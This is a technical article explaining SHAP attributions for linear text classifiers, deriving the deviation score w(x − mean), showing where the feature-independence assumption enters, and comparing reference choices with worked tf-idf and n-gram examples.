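# SHAP scores for linear text classifiers: weight times deviation from the mean, and the independence assumption

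## Linear text classifiers, tf-idf n-grams and Shapley values

A text classifier assigns a document to a category, such as spam or not spam for an e-mail, or positive or negative for a review. A linear text classifier has a fixed number, called a weight, for each word or phrase in its vocabulary. It multiplies each weight by a measure of how prominent that word or phrase is in the document, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. These classifiers are quick to train and work better than one might expect from such simple models.

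*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining the predictions of any model. It divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's input features, which for a text classifier can show which words drove a document's label. In a linear model, each feature's share is its weight times its value minus its average, or *w*(*x* − mean(*x*)). This formula matches Lundberg and Lee's definition only if the features are statistically independent, a condition that fails when the features include both a phrase and the words inside it.

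A typical example is the notebook *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* in the documentation of the shap Python library. The notebook trains a linear classifier on IMDB film reviews, and the classifier gets 85% of 5,000 held-out reviews right. The notebook then plots how far each word moved the prediction for individual reviews. Some words in these plots do not occur in the review, because the absence of "bad" can matter as much as the presence of a word of praise.

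### From text to a vector

A linear model takes a fixed number of inputs, but documents vary in length. The usual solution is a table with one row per document and one column per distinct word, where each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document. The table does not record word order. In an example from *Feature extraction*, a chapter of the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" have identical rows.

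An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words used as one feature; a unigram has one word, a bigram two. Adding columns for bigrams or longer n-grams recovers some of the word order. In the user guide's corpus of four sentences, bigrams raise the number of columns from 9 to 21, and the question now differs from the statement because only the question contains "is this". Runs of characters can also be features, and they tolerate misspellings. "Words" and the misspelt "wprds" have no word in common, but they share four of their eight distinct two-character runs, counting the spaces around each word.

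Default settings determine which n-grams can appear in a list of scored features. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, which builds the tf-idf table, the tool lowercases the text, keeps only words of two or more characters and treats punctuation as just a separator. It then forms bigrams from the remaining words, so "not a good film" and "Certainly not. Good acting, though." both yield "not good".

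The minimum document frequency setting (min_df) removes every term that occurs in fewer training documents than a threshold, which the IMDB notebook sets to ten. A two-word phrase can fall below the threshold even when both of its words stay above it. The vocabulary stays fixed after the tool fits it to the training documents, so a word that appears only in a new document has no column, and therefore no weight or score, even if it matters to a human reader.

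Ten thousand short e-mails contain about 100,000 distinct words, but each e-mail uses only 100 to 1,000 of them, so more than 99% of the table's cells are typically zero, according to the scikit-learn documentation. Such data is called sparse. Because most cells are zero, software stores only the non-zero ones.

Raw counts have an obvious drawback: "the" and "is" dwarf everything else. The standard remedy is tf-idf, term frequency times inverse document frequency, which scales a term's count up if few documents contain the term. With n for the number of training documents and df(t) for the number that contain term t, the library's default is

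idf(t) = ln( (1 + n) / (1 + df(t)) ) + 1

The ones inside the fraction act like one extra document that contains every term, and they prevent division by zero. The one at the end gives a nonzero weight to terms that occur in every document, for which the logarithm is zero. Textbooks often give ln( n / (1 + df(t)) ) instead, so a feature value computed from a textbook formula will not match the library's. After the multiplication, the library divides each document's vector by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the vector of every non-empty document has length 1.

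Ten short reviews are enough to do this by hand. Suppose four of them contain "not", seven contain "good", two contain the bigram "not good", and these three terms make up the whole vocabulary. For a review that reads just "not good":

| Term | Count | df | idf | Count × idf | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 4 | ln(11/5) + 1 = 1.788 | 1.788 | 0.559 |
| good | 1 | 7 | ln(11/8) + 1 = 1.318 | 1.318 | 0.412 |
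| not good | 1 | 2 | ln(11/3) + 1 = 2.299 | 2.299 | 0.719 |

The vector's length before scaling is √(1.788² + 1.318² + 2.299²) = 3.197, and dividing by it gives the last column. Each term occurs once, so the bigram gets the largest value because it is the rarest. The scaling also makes the values depend on each other, because adding another term to the review would increase the length and shrink all three.

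### The weighted sum

Write x_i for the value of feature i in a document, w_i for its weight, M for the number of features and b for the intercept, a constant that belongs to no feature. A linear classifier computes

z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_M x_M + b

Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier for text, turns z into a probability with the function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Solving for z gives z = ln( p / (1 − p) ), the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.

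In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a film review using six hand-made features. The review has three positive words (weight 2.5), two negative words (−5.0), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5) and no exclamation mark (2.0). The sixth feature is the logarithm of the review's length, 4.19, with weight 0.7. Multiplying each feature's value by its weight gives 7.5, −10, −1.2, 1.5, 0 and 2.93. Adding these to the intercept of 0.1 gives 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

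Those products don't by themselves show which features drove the label. For example, the length feature's product of 2.93 is the third-largest in size, and without it the review would be classified as negative, but any review of about the same length gets about the same product. Whether length drove this label therefore depends on what the review is compared with, which the weights alone don't determine.

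Contributions add up in log-odds, not in probabilities. One extra unit of log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, but it raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 and a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. A positive contribution favors the class labeled 1, which is easy to get backwards. The SHAP notebook describes higher scores as making a review more likely to be negative, but its next sentence describes the features in red, which have positive scores, as raising the chance of a positive review. The second description is correct because the code labels positive reviews 1.

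A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of weighted sum but finds the weights differently in training. Its usual loss, the hinge loss or its square, is zero for training documents that are on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it, and grows as documents come too close to the boundary or cross it. In scikit-learn's *LinearSVC*, the score is proportional to the document's signed distance from the boundary, and a positive score means class 1. Support vector machines do not produce probabilities directly, as scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* points out, so their scores are not log-odds, but everything that follows from the weighted sum still holds for them.

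A classifier with tens of thousands of n-grams can fit its training labels too well. A term that occurs only in positive reviews, perhaps by chance, gets a very large weight. A penalty on large weights counters this.

The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises. It typically produces many small weights and very few that are exactly zero.

The L1 penalty instead adds the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. In a scikit-learn demonstration on images of handwritten digits, 84% of the weights were zero under a strong L1 penalty and 5% under L2.

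scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies an L2 penalty by default. The setting C has long controlled the penalty's strength, with smaller values giving a stronger penalty, but the development version replaces it with alpha, which equals 1/C. The IMDB notebook uses C = 0.1, which makes the penalty ten times as strong as the default. The weights used in an explanation therefore depend partly on this choice.

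### Dividing a total among players

The "SH" in SHAP stands for Shapley. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the proceeds of joint work among people who contribute unequally. Suppose two translators, Ann and Ben, can earn 10 and 20 a day alone but 50 together. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, Ann brings in 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben starts, he brings in 20 and Ann adds 30. There is no reason to favor either order, so Shapley's solution averages them. Ann gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and Ben gets (40 + 20)/2 = 30. Each gets what he or she could earn alone, plus half of the extra 20 they earn by working together.

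With M players the recipe is the same. Line the players up in every possible order, note how much the total rises when player i joins those already present, and average over all M! orders. Let v(S) be what a group S earns by itself. Many orders put the same group S ahead of player i, and collecting them gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S without player i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For three players there are six orders. Player 1 comes first in two of them, last in two, after only player 2 in one, and after only player 3 in one, so the fractions are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

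Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, list four properties of this division:

- Efficiency: the players' values, together with v(∅), whatever the empty group already has, add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy player: someone who never adds anything to any group gets zero.
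- Linearity: if the payoffs of two games are added, each player's values add too, and if all payoffs are multiplied by a constant, so are the values.

No other division has all four.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because M players form 2^M groups. Ten players form 1,024 groups, but a vocabulary of n-grams forms far too many to compute. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten features. Linear models avoid this problem because the long sum simplifies when the model has such a simple form.

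### A model does not come with a value function

To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as the players and the model's output as the total. Ann and Ben can each work a day alone, so we can observe what each earns without the other. But a trained classifier accepts only complete feature vectors, so it has no output for "the review contains 'good', and nothing is known about the other features". We therefore have to choose a value function, a rule v(S) that defines the model's output when only the features in S are known.

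In text data, a zero means that the term does not occur, which is itself information about the text. Leaving unknown cells at zero, though it looks natural, therefore treats a review that may or may not contain "not" as one that does not contain it.

Another option, used by an older method called Shapley regression values, is to train a separate model for every subset of features and compare their predictions. The resulting scores describe all of these models, most of which are not used for anything else. Lundberg and Lee keep a single trained model and average its output over the values that the unknown features might take, given the known ones. Aas and colleagues do the same but note that a conditional median might also be appropriate.

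The uniqueness result establishes only one way of dividing the total for a given value function v, but it doesn't determine which v to use. Two analysts with different value functions can both satisfy all four properties and still report different scores for the same word in the same document.

With only three features, a reader can follow such differences by hand. This example uses the ten short reviews again, but with plain presence features, which are 1 if the term occurs and 0 if not. (The scikit-learn tool produces these with its binary option on and both the idf factor and the scaling off.) The weights are −0.5 for "not", 1 for "good" and −2 for "not good", and the intercept is 0.

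| Reviews | For example | not | good | not good | Output (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "good value" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "not good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | "good but not cheap" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | "not cheap" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | "slow service" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These ten reviews are the background data, the documents used to compute averages. The means of the three features are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The average output, or base value, is (4 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0)/10 = 0.1. Because the model is a weighted sum, its output at the feature means is also −0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1.

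For the review "not good", the model outputs −1.5, which is 1.6 below the base value and corresponds to a probability of about 0.18 that the review is positive. If v(∅) is the average output and v of all three features is the prediction, the three scores must add up to −1.6 by efficiency. How this total is divided among "not", "good" and "not good" depends on the values of v for the six subsets other than the empty and full sets.

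## Deriving the score and finding where independence enters

The six missing values depend on how we replace the features outside S. Interventional SHAP takes replacement values from the background data without regard to the known features. Conditional SHAP averages only over documents that agree with the explained document on the known features. For a linear model, the interventional rule always produces the deviation score w_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the mean of feature i in the background data. The conditional rule is guaranteed to produce the same score only if knowing some features never changes the mean of another.

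### From the definition to the formula

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional rule but mostly compute it with the interventional one. Write f(x) for the model's output, x_S for the values of the known features, x_R for the values of the rest, and E for an average, with a vertical bar for "given". Their route from the definition to something computable is then:

v(S) = E[ f(x) | x_S ]

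= E[ f(x_S, x_R) | x_S ]

≈ E[ f(x_S, x_R) ], averaging over x_R alone (assuming independence)

≈ f( x_S, E[x_R] ) (assuming linearity)

The second expression only restates the definition, because the known features have fixed values and we can average over the others. We assume independence when we replace the average over documents that match the known feature values with an average over all documents.

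The last expression replaces the average of many outputs with the output at the average feature values. For a linear model the two are exactly equal, and in the ten-document example both are 0.1, the base value. The equality fails for probabilities, since the ten reviews' probabilities average 0.529 while a log-odds of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.525. The derivation therefore applies to the log-odds of a logistic regression, not its probabilities.

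Lundberg and Lee's Corollary 1 states the result for a linear model with weights w_i and intercept b:

φ_0 = b and φ_i = w_i (x_i − E[x_i])

The formula for φ_i is the deviation score. The formula for the base value φ_0 contains a slip, which the worked example below exposes.

Lundberg and Lee note that the result is older than their paper. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, present it as the starting point for a more general method. They describe the score as a feature's contribution at its current value minus its average contribution. They also call it "situational importance", a name they trace to Christopher Achen's 1982 book on regression. In their example, the model is 2x_1 − 3x_2 + 4 and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the scores at x_1 = 1/2 and x_2 = 1/3 are 1 and −1.

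They derive the score by replacing one feature's value with its mean and subtracting the new prediction from the original. All the other terms cancel, leaving w_i(x_i − μ_i). This derivation doesn't use subsets or assume independence.

Changing one feature at a time is enough for a linear model but not in general. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with a model that outputs 1 if either of two binary features is 1. When both are 1, changing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both features would get a score of zero. To avoid this, they average over all subsets of features, which leads them to the Shapley value. Their value function is a conditional average, like Lundberg and Lee's, and they also assume independence only afterwards, to make a sampling algorithm practical.

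### The interventional proof

Let the features in S keep the explained document's values, and let the others take their values from a randomly drawn background document. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on each other. So

v(S) = b + Σ_{j in S} w_j x_j + Σ_{j not in S} w_j μ_j

When feature i joins S, its term changes from w_i μ_i to w_i x_i and every other term stays as it was:

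v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w_i (x_i − μ_i)

The right-hand side does not contain S, so feature i adds the same amount to every group it joins. The Shapley formula takes a weighted average of these equal amounts, with weights that sum to 1, so φ_i = w_i(x_i − μ_i).

The proof uses only the means of the data, so the score is exact even if two features are copies of each other or one never occurs without the other. Any other weighted average over the groups would give the same score as Shapley's. The formula also reduces the computation from 2^M values of v to one subtraction and one multiplication per feature.

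For the review "not good", whose features are (1, 1, 1), the scores are:

| Term | Weight | Value | Mean | Value − mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| good | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.30 |
| not good | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.60 |

They add up to −1.60, and adding the base value of 0.1 gives the model's output, −1.5. "Good" gets only 0.30 despite its weight of 1, because seven of the ten reviews contain it and its presence is unremarkable. (Measured against an empty document instead of the average one, the scores would equal the weights.)

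The long way round gives the same numbers. This table has the interventional v for all eight subsets, arranged to show what "not" adds to each group:

| Already known | v before adding "not" | v after adding "not" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| good | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| not good | −1.5 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| good, not good | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

"Not" and "not good" are plainly dependent in these ten reviews, and yet the difference never moves.

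Dependence among the unknown features doesn't affect v(S) either. One could draw all their values from the same background document, which preserves the relations between them, or draw each value from a different document, which destroys those relations. The choice matters for some models. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give the example of a model that multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are each 1 half the time. The model's average output is 0.5 if the features are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. A linear model has no products of features, so both procedures give the same v(S). Setting every unknown feature to its mean also gives that v(S), as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

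### The base value in Corollary 1

If φ_0 were b, the scores for "not good" would add up to 0 − 1.60 = −1.60, but the model outputs −1.5. The gap is the 0.1 that the average review scores. In general, starting from b gives

b + Σ w_i (x_i − μ_i) = f(x) − Σ w_i μ_i

which misses the prediction by Σ w_i μ_i. Aas and colleagues give the correct base value:

φ_0 = b + Σ w_j E[x_j]

This is the average output, which equals b if all the means are zero or the weighted means cancel. The slip could not have shown up in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, because both features average zero there, so the intercept of 4 is also the average prediction.

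Lundberg and Lee's paper supports the correction. Its first required property, local accuracy, is that φ_0 and the scores add up to the prediction, and a diagram labels the base value as the average output. Theorem 2, from which the paper derives the corollary, also supports the correction. It obtains Shapley values from a weighted regression that predicts v(S) based on which features are in S, with the constant term fixed at v(∅). In the linear case this regression fits perfectly, with deviation scores as its coefficients and b + Σ w_j μ_j as its constant.

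The slip doesn't change the individual scores, but it matters to anyone who implements the corollary as written. Count and tf-idf features are never negative, so every term that occurs in the background data has a positive mean. Σ w_j μ_j is therefore rarely zero, and a plot that starts at the intercept will usually end at the wrong prediction. The shap library's tool for linear models, *LinearExplainer*, avoids this. According to its SHAP page, each document's scores sum to the output minus the expected output, which the tool stores separately as expected_value.

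### The conditional proof

Under the conditional rule, the unknown features no longer sit at their overall means. Each sits at its mean among documents that share the known values:

v(S) = b + Σ_{j in S} w_j x_j + Σ_{j not in S} w_j E[x_j | x_S]

Aas and colleagues derive this expression (without the intercept, which cancels anyway) and add that estimating the conditional means is not straightforward in general. Subtracting v(S) from v(S ∪ {i}) shows what feature i now adds:

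v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w_i (x_i − E[x_i | x_S]) + Σ_{j not in S, j ≠ i} w_j ( E[x_j | x_S, x_i] − E[x_j | x_S] )

This differs from the interventional result in two ways. Feature i's deviation is measured from its mean given the known features. Feature i also gets credit, through the sum on the right, for how its value changes the expected values of the features that are still unknown.

Take "not" as the first feature to become known. Four of the ten reviews contain it. Among those four, the mean of "good" is 0.75 instead of 0.7, and the mean of "not good" is 0.5 instead of 0.2. So "not" adds

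−0.5 × (1 − 0.4) + 1 × (0.75 − 0.7) − 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.30 + 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.85

Only −0.30 of this comes from the weight of "not". Most of the rest arises because a review containing "not" is more likely to contain "not good", which has a large negative weight. The contribution of "not" now also depends on which features are already known. If "not good" is known to be present, "not" must be present too, so learning that it is present adds nothing. Averaging over all the orders gives conditional scores of about −0.46, +0.02 and −1.17, which also sum to −1.60.

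The same mechanism can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time, and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The interventional scores are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, while the conditional scores are 0.25 for each.

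If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the average of any other, so every E[x_j | x_S] equals μ_j. The sum on the right is then zero, the remaining term becomes w_i(x_i − μ_i), and the conditional score equals the deviation score. Sundararajan and Najmi prove more generally that the two kinds of Shapley value coincide under independence for any model.

### A weaker condition than independence

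For a linear model, the conditional proof needs less than independence. The distribution of the unknown features enters v(S) only through their means, so it is enough that

E[x_j | x_S] = E[x_j]

for every set S and every feature j outside it. Statisticians call this mean independence. If it holds, the conditional v(S) equals the interventional v(S) for every subset, and so do the Shapley values. A feature with weight zero drops out of the formula for v(S), so its own mean is free to vary with the others. It still has to be uninformative about the means of the features the model does use.

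Mean independence allows some kinds of dependence. For example, a pair of features that takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often is dependent, because whenever one feature is non-zero the other must be zero. But each feature averages zero whatever value the other has. Deviation scores are therefore exact conditional SHAP values for any linear model of these two features.

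This relaxation is of little use for text. The mean of a presence feature is the probability that the term occurs, so requiring that mean to stay the same whatever else is known still requires the terms in the model to be independent. Counts and tf-idf values could in principle be dependent and still satisfy the condition, but a bigram and its words can't. If "not" has the value zero in a document, so does "not good", and the bigram's conditional mean falls from a positive value to zero.

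### Why zero correlation is not enough

Near-zero correlations between features do not guarantee that the deviation scores equal the conditional SHAP values. Correlation measures only linear relationships between pairs of features, so a feature's conditional mean can still change with the values of other features when every correlation is zero.

Suppose the background data consists of three reviews, "bad", "very good" and "very very bad". The count of "very" is 0, 1 and 2, and "good" appears only in the second review. The correlation between the two features is zero because "good" is absent at both the low and high counts of "very". But "good" always appears when "very" appears once, although its overall mean is 1/3. If a model gives "good" a weight of 1 and "very" a weight of 0, the deviation scores for the review "very good" are 2/3 for "good" and 0 for "very", while the conditional scores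 are 1/3 each.

This example cannot occur with presence features, because two binary features with zero correlation are independent. With three features, however, a correlation check can still miss dependence. Suppose four kinds of document are equally common, with features (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Every pair of features is independent, so all the correlations are zero, but any two features determine the third. With a weight of 1 on the third feature and 0 on the others, the deviation scores of the document (1, 1, 0) are 0, 0 and −1/2, while its conditional scores are −1/12, −1/12 and −1/3.

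Zero correlation is enough when the features jointly follow a normal distribution, because a conditional mean is then the overall mean plus a correction that is zero when the unknown features are uncorrelated with the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to compute conditional scores for linear models. In one of its simulations, the weights are 1, 2 and 3 and each feature is one unit above its mean. When the features are uncorrelated, both kinds of score are 1, 2 and 3. N-gram features are far from normally distributed, since they are zero in most documents and positive in a few.

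### What the assumption is needed for

We need independence, or at least mean independence, to call the deviation score a conditional SHAP value, the quantity in Lundberg and Lee's definition. We don't need it to compute the score or to make the scores add up. The adding up is plain algebra:

Σ w_i (x_i − μ_i) = f(x) − E[f(x)]

This identity holds for any data, but it doesn't show that the deviation score divides the total correctly, because the conditional scores have the same total. Janzing and colleagues compared interventional and conditional estimates on simulated normal data and on smartphone sensor recordings. They took the deviation score as the true contribution and found that the conditional estimates departed from it much further than the interventional ones did. Because the deviation score is itself the interventional score, these experiments can show how far apart the two methods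 are but not which one is better.

Even the interventional estimates in these experiments were slightly off. For the sensor data, the researchers computed Shapley values from 1,000 rows but took the benchmark's means from all 10,299. By the proof, an interventional score for a linear model can differ from the benchmark only by the difference in means times the weight. This fits their remark that in the simulations the most precise results came mainly from features with a weight of zero.

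Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give "very wrong" explanations even for a simple linear model, while Janzing and colleagues argue that the supposed approximation is the right quantity. These claims don't conflict mathematically, because they judge the score by different standards. Aas and colleagues take the conditional Shapley value as the truth, and by that standard the deviation scores of "not good" are off, by as much as 0.43 for the bigram. Janzing and colleagues want to know what happens to the output when someone sets a model input to a given value, and for that question the deviation score is exact.

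Many descriptions blur this distinction. The SHAP page on *LinearExplainer* introduces the deviation score by "assuming features are independent". Further down, it more accurately describes the interventional approach as breaking the dependence between features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also describes interventional Shapley values as assuming independence, and adds that they involve impossible combinations of feature values when the features are dependent.

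The interventional rule does create impossible combinations. To compute v for "not good" alone, it inserts the bigram into reviews such as "good value", which produces a feature vector that includes "not good" but not "not". No text has that vector. A linear model still returns a number for it, and the formula for v(S) remains exact, but the number does not describe the model's behavior on any possible review.

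Anyone reporting deviation scores for an n-gram classifier should therefore call them interventional SHAP values and name the background data. "SHAP values, assuming independent features" is a poor label because n-gram features are not independent and the calculation never assumes they are.

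## Choosing the reference: average document, empty document or a comparison group

The deviation score depends on the background data only through the feature means, which together form the reference against which we measure a document. Any other reference r gives feature i the score w_i(x_i − r_i), and the scores add up to f(x) − f(r). The choice of reference determines whether words absent from a review can appear in its explanation, and sometimes which word ranks first.

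### What the mean does to sparse features

Most n-grams occur in few documents, so their means are close to zero. For example, a term with the value 0.1 in 1% of documents and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.001. It scores 0.099w_i where it is present, which is close to w_i x_i = 0.1w_i. Where it is absent, it scores −w_i μ_i = −0.001w_i, which is 99 times smaller and has the opposite sign. The absence of a negative word therefore counts slightly in a review's favor.

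For common terms the gap narrows or reverses. "Good" occurs in seven of the ten example reviews, so it scores +0.3 where it is present and −0.7 where it is absent. Here are the scores for two of those reviews:

| Review | not | good | not good | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good value" | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 1 |
| "slow service" | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

The term with the top score for "good value" is "not good", which doesn't appear in the review. It scores higher than "good", the only vocabulary term that does appear. "Slow service" contains no vocabulary terms, so the model's input is the same as for an empty document, and the explanation consists entirely of absent terms.

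With a real vocabulary, every document lacks thousands of terms. Suppose there are 20,000 presence features, each term occurs in 1% of documents, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. A typical document contains 200 of the terms. Ignoring signs, each of these terms has a score of 0.099, for a total of 19.8. The other 19,800 terms have scores of only 0.001 each, but these also total 19.8.

Deviations above a mean balance deviations below it, so for presence features, absent terms account for exactly half of the total absolute score over the background data. For tf-idf values, they account for at most half, because a term can be present and still fall below its mean. When the scores of a document's absent terms are added with their signs, the positive and negative scores usually largely cancel, and the sum is minus the amount that those terms contribute to the average document's score.

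### The empty document as reference

If we set the reference to zero, each feature's score is w_i x_i, and the scores and the intercept add up to the model's output. Chen and colleagues call this a reasonable way to explain a linear model, but they point out that it implicitly compares each feature with a value of zero. For text, this means comparing the document with an empty one.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method that predates SHAP, makes the same comparison. It fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a document. For word counts, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, each copy either keeps a word's original count or sets it to zero. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME returns when the classifier is itself linear and uses tf-idf values. Each word in the document gets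 approximately

1.36 × w_i × x_i

The factor exceeds 1 because LIME deletes words, and the tf-idf scaling raises the values of the words that remain. The approximation assumes that no single word dominates the document and that LIME weights all its altered copies equally. It still matched 100 runs with LIME's default settings on a document with 29 distinct words. Since the factor is about the same for every word, LIME ranks the words of such a document almost exactly as the zero reference does.

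One objection to using zero as the reference is that its meaning can depend on how someone coded the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with a gender feature. A man's gender gets a score of zero if male is coded as 0, but −10 in the equivalent model where male is coded as 1. With the mean as the reference, the score is the same under either coding. The objection is weaker for text, where zero naturally means that a word is absent and nobody codes absence as 1.

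A more serious problem is that an absent word always scores zero, however much its absence distinguishes the document from others. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls this the "zero-baseline insensitivity problem". An empty document also isn't always neutral, because its output is the intercept b, which is 0 in the ten-document example but can take any value in a trained classifier.

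Using the median does not solve the problem of choosing a reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change an explanation fundamentally. In sparse text, the median of almost every term is zero, so the median document is nearly empty. In the ten-document example, the median is (0, 1, 0), which is also the vector for "good value". With the median as the reference, every feature in that review would score zero.

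### The average document and comparison groups

The mean is also an unrealistic reference, since no review contains 0.7 of a "good". Chen and colleagues raise this objection to mean references in general, but it matters little for a linear model, because the deviation score equals the average of the scores from comparing the document with each background document in turn. In "good value", the word "good" scores 0 against each of the seven reviews that contain it and 1 against each of the other three, for an average of 0.3. Sundararajan and Najmi likewise define Shapley values with a random reference as the average over single references.

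According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), a Google white paper recommends using a single reference only when there is an informative value to compare with. That caution isn't needed for a linear model, because the reference documents affect the scores only through their mean. The important choice is which documents to include in that mean.

The mean needn't be taken over all the documents. Chen and colleagues mention explaining an older man's predicted mortality risk relative to other older men, which is a different question from how he compares with everyone. A text analyst might similarly compare a hotel review only with other hotel reviews, so that "room" and "breakfast" no longer stand out. Or the analyst might ask why a review was classified as positive when others were classified as negative, and take the mean over the negative ones.

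The table shows how much this matters for "good value", whose output is 1. The scores are rounded.

| Reference | Output at reference | not | good | not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten reviews | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| Empty document | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Mean of the three with negative outputs | −1.17 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +1.33 | +2.17 |
| Mean of the five with positive outputs | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
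| Mean of the three with outputs nearest 0.10 | 0.17 | +0.17 | +0.67 | 0 | +0.83 |

Two of the three negative reviews contain "not good", so its absence is the main difference between "good value" and those reviews. All five positive reviews contain "good", so the word has a score of zero when they are the reference.

The last row follows Hentschel's *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), which argues that the background should depend on the question. To explain why an output differs from the average output, Hentschel uses only real cases whose outputs are close to the average. One argument for this, that the output at the mean input can differ from the mean output, doesn't apply to linear models. Even for these models, the choice of background matters, because the first and last rows have similar totals but rank "good" and "not good" in opposite orders, so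 matching the base value doesn't determine the individual scores.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) instead uses a background of counterfactuals, which are cases near the explained one that get the opposite decision. This suits someone who wants to know what to change, such as a rejected loan applicant. But each explained case then has its own reference, so scores from different cases are harder to compare.

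The mix of classes in the background has a similar effect. If 95% of the background e-mails are legitimate, the average e-mail is close to the average legitimate one, so the scores of a spam message mostly show how it differs from legitimate mail. The same message and weights would give different scores with an evenly split background.

The mean of all documents of the relevant kind is a sensible default for most purposes, because people often want to know what makes a document unusual. The zero reference is better for the narrower question of how much each word in the text adds to the weighted sum.

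### What a change of reference leaves alone

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the reference. Suppose we replace reference r with another reference r′. The score of feature i changes by

w_i(x_i − r′_i) − w_i(x_i − r_i) = w_i(r_i − r′_i)

The document's own value x_i cancels, so the change is the same for every document. For example, switching the reference from the mean to the empty document changes the scores of "not", "good" and "not good" by −0.2, +0.7 and −0.4 in all ten reviews.

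It follows that the difference between two documents x and y doesn't depend on the reference:

φ_i(x) − φ_i(y) = w_i(x_i − y_i)

The word "good" scores 1 more in "good value" than in "slow service", whether we measure from the mean (0.3 and −0.7) or from zero (1 and 0). Error in the means from a small background sample does not change this difference either, provided that every document uses the same sample.

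Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, prove the corresponding result for naive Bayes. This classifier adds up one term per feature, the logarithm of how much more probable the feature's value is in one class than in the other. Subtracting each term's average over the training data turns the terms into Shapley values. Because these averages are constants, subtracting them doesn't change the distance between any two cases. The choice of reference therefore doesn't matter for clustering documents by their scores, finding the documents with the most similar explanations, or sorting documents by the score of a single word.

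Changing the reference can change the ranking of words within a document, because each word's score shifts by a different amount. In "good value", "good" moves from second place to first when the reference changes from the mean to zero. With presence features, changing the reference can bring a score to zero but can't reverse its sign. For example, switching from the mean to zero moves the score of "good" from −0.7 to 0 in a review that lacks the word.

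Changing the reference can flip the sign of a word's score only if the feature values are graded, as with tf-idf. For example, a word with a positive weight and a value of 0.05 has a positive score against the empty document but a negative score against a group in which its mean is 0.08.

### Why an absent word is not a missing feature

One of the properties that Lundberg and Lee require of an explanation seems to forbid scores for absent words. They call it missingness, and it states that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero:

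x′_i = 0 implies φ_i = 0

The symbol x′_i is an entry in the simplified inputs, a list of ones and zeros separate from the feature values. The meaning of a zero in that list depends on the method. In SHAP, 1 marks a feature whose value we know and 0 marks one whose value we don't. When we explain a complete document, we know every value, including the zeros. "Slow service" has the feature values (0, 0, 0) but the simplified inputs (1, 1, 1), so missingness places no restriction on its scores.

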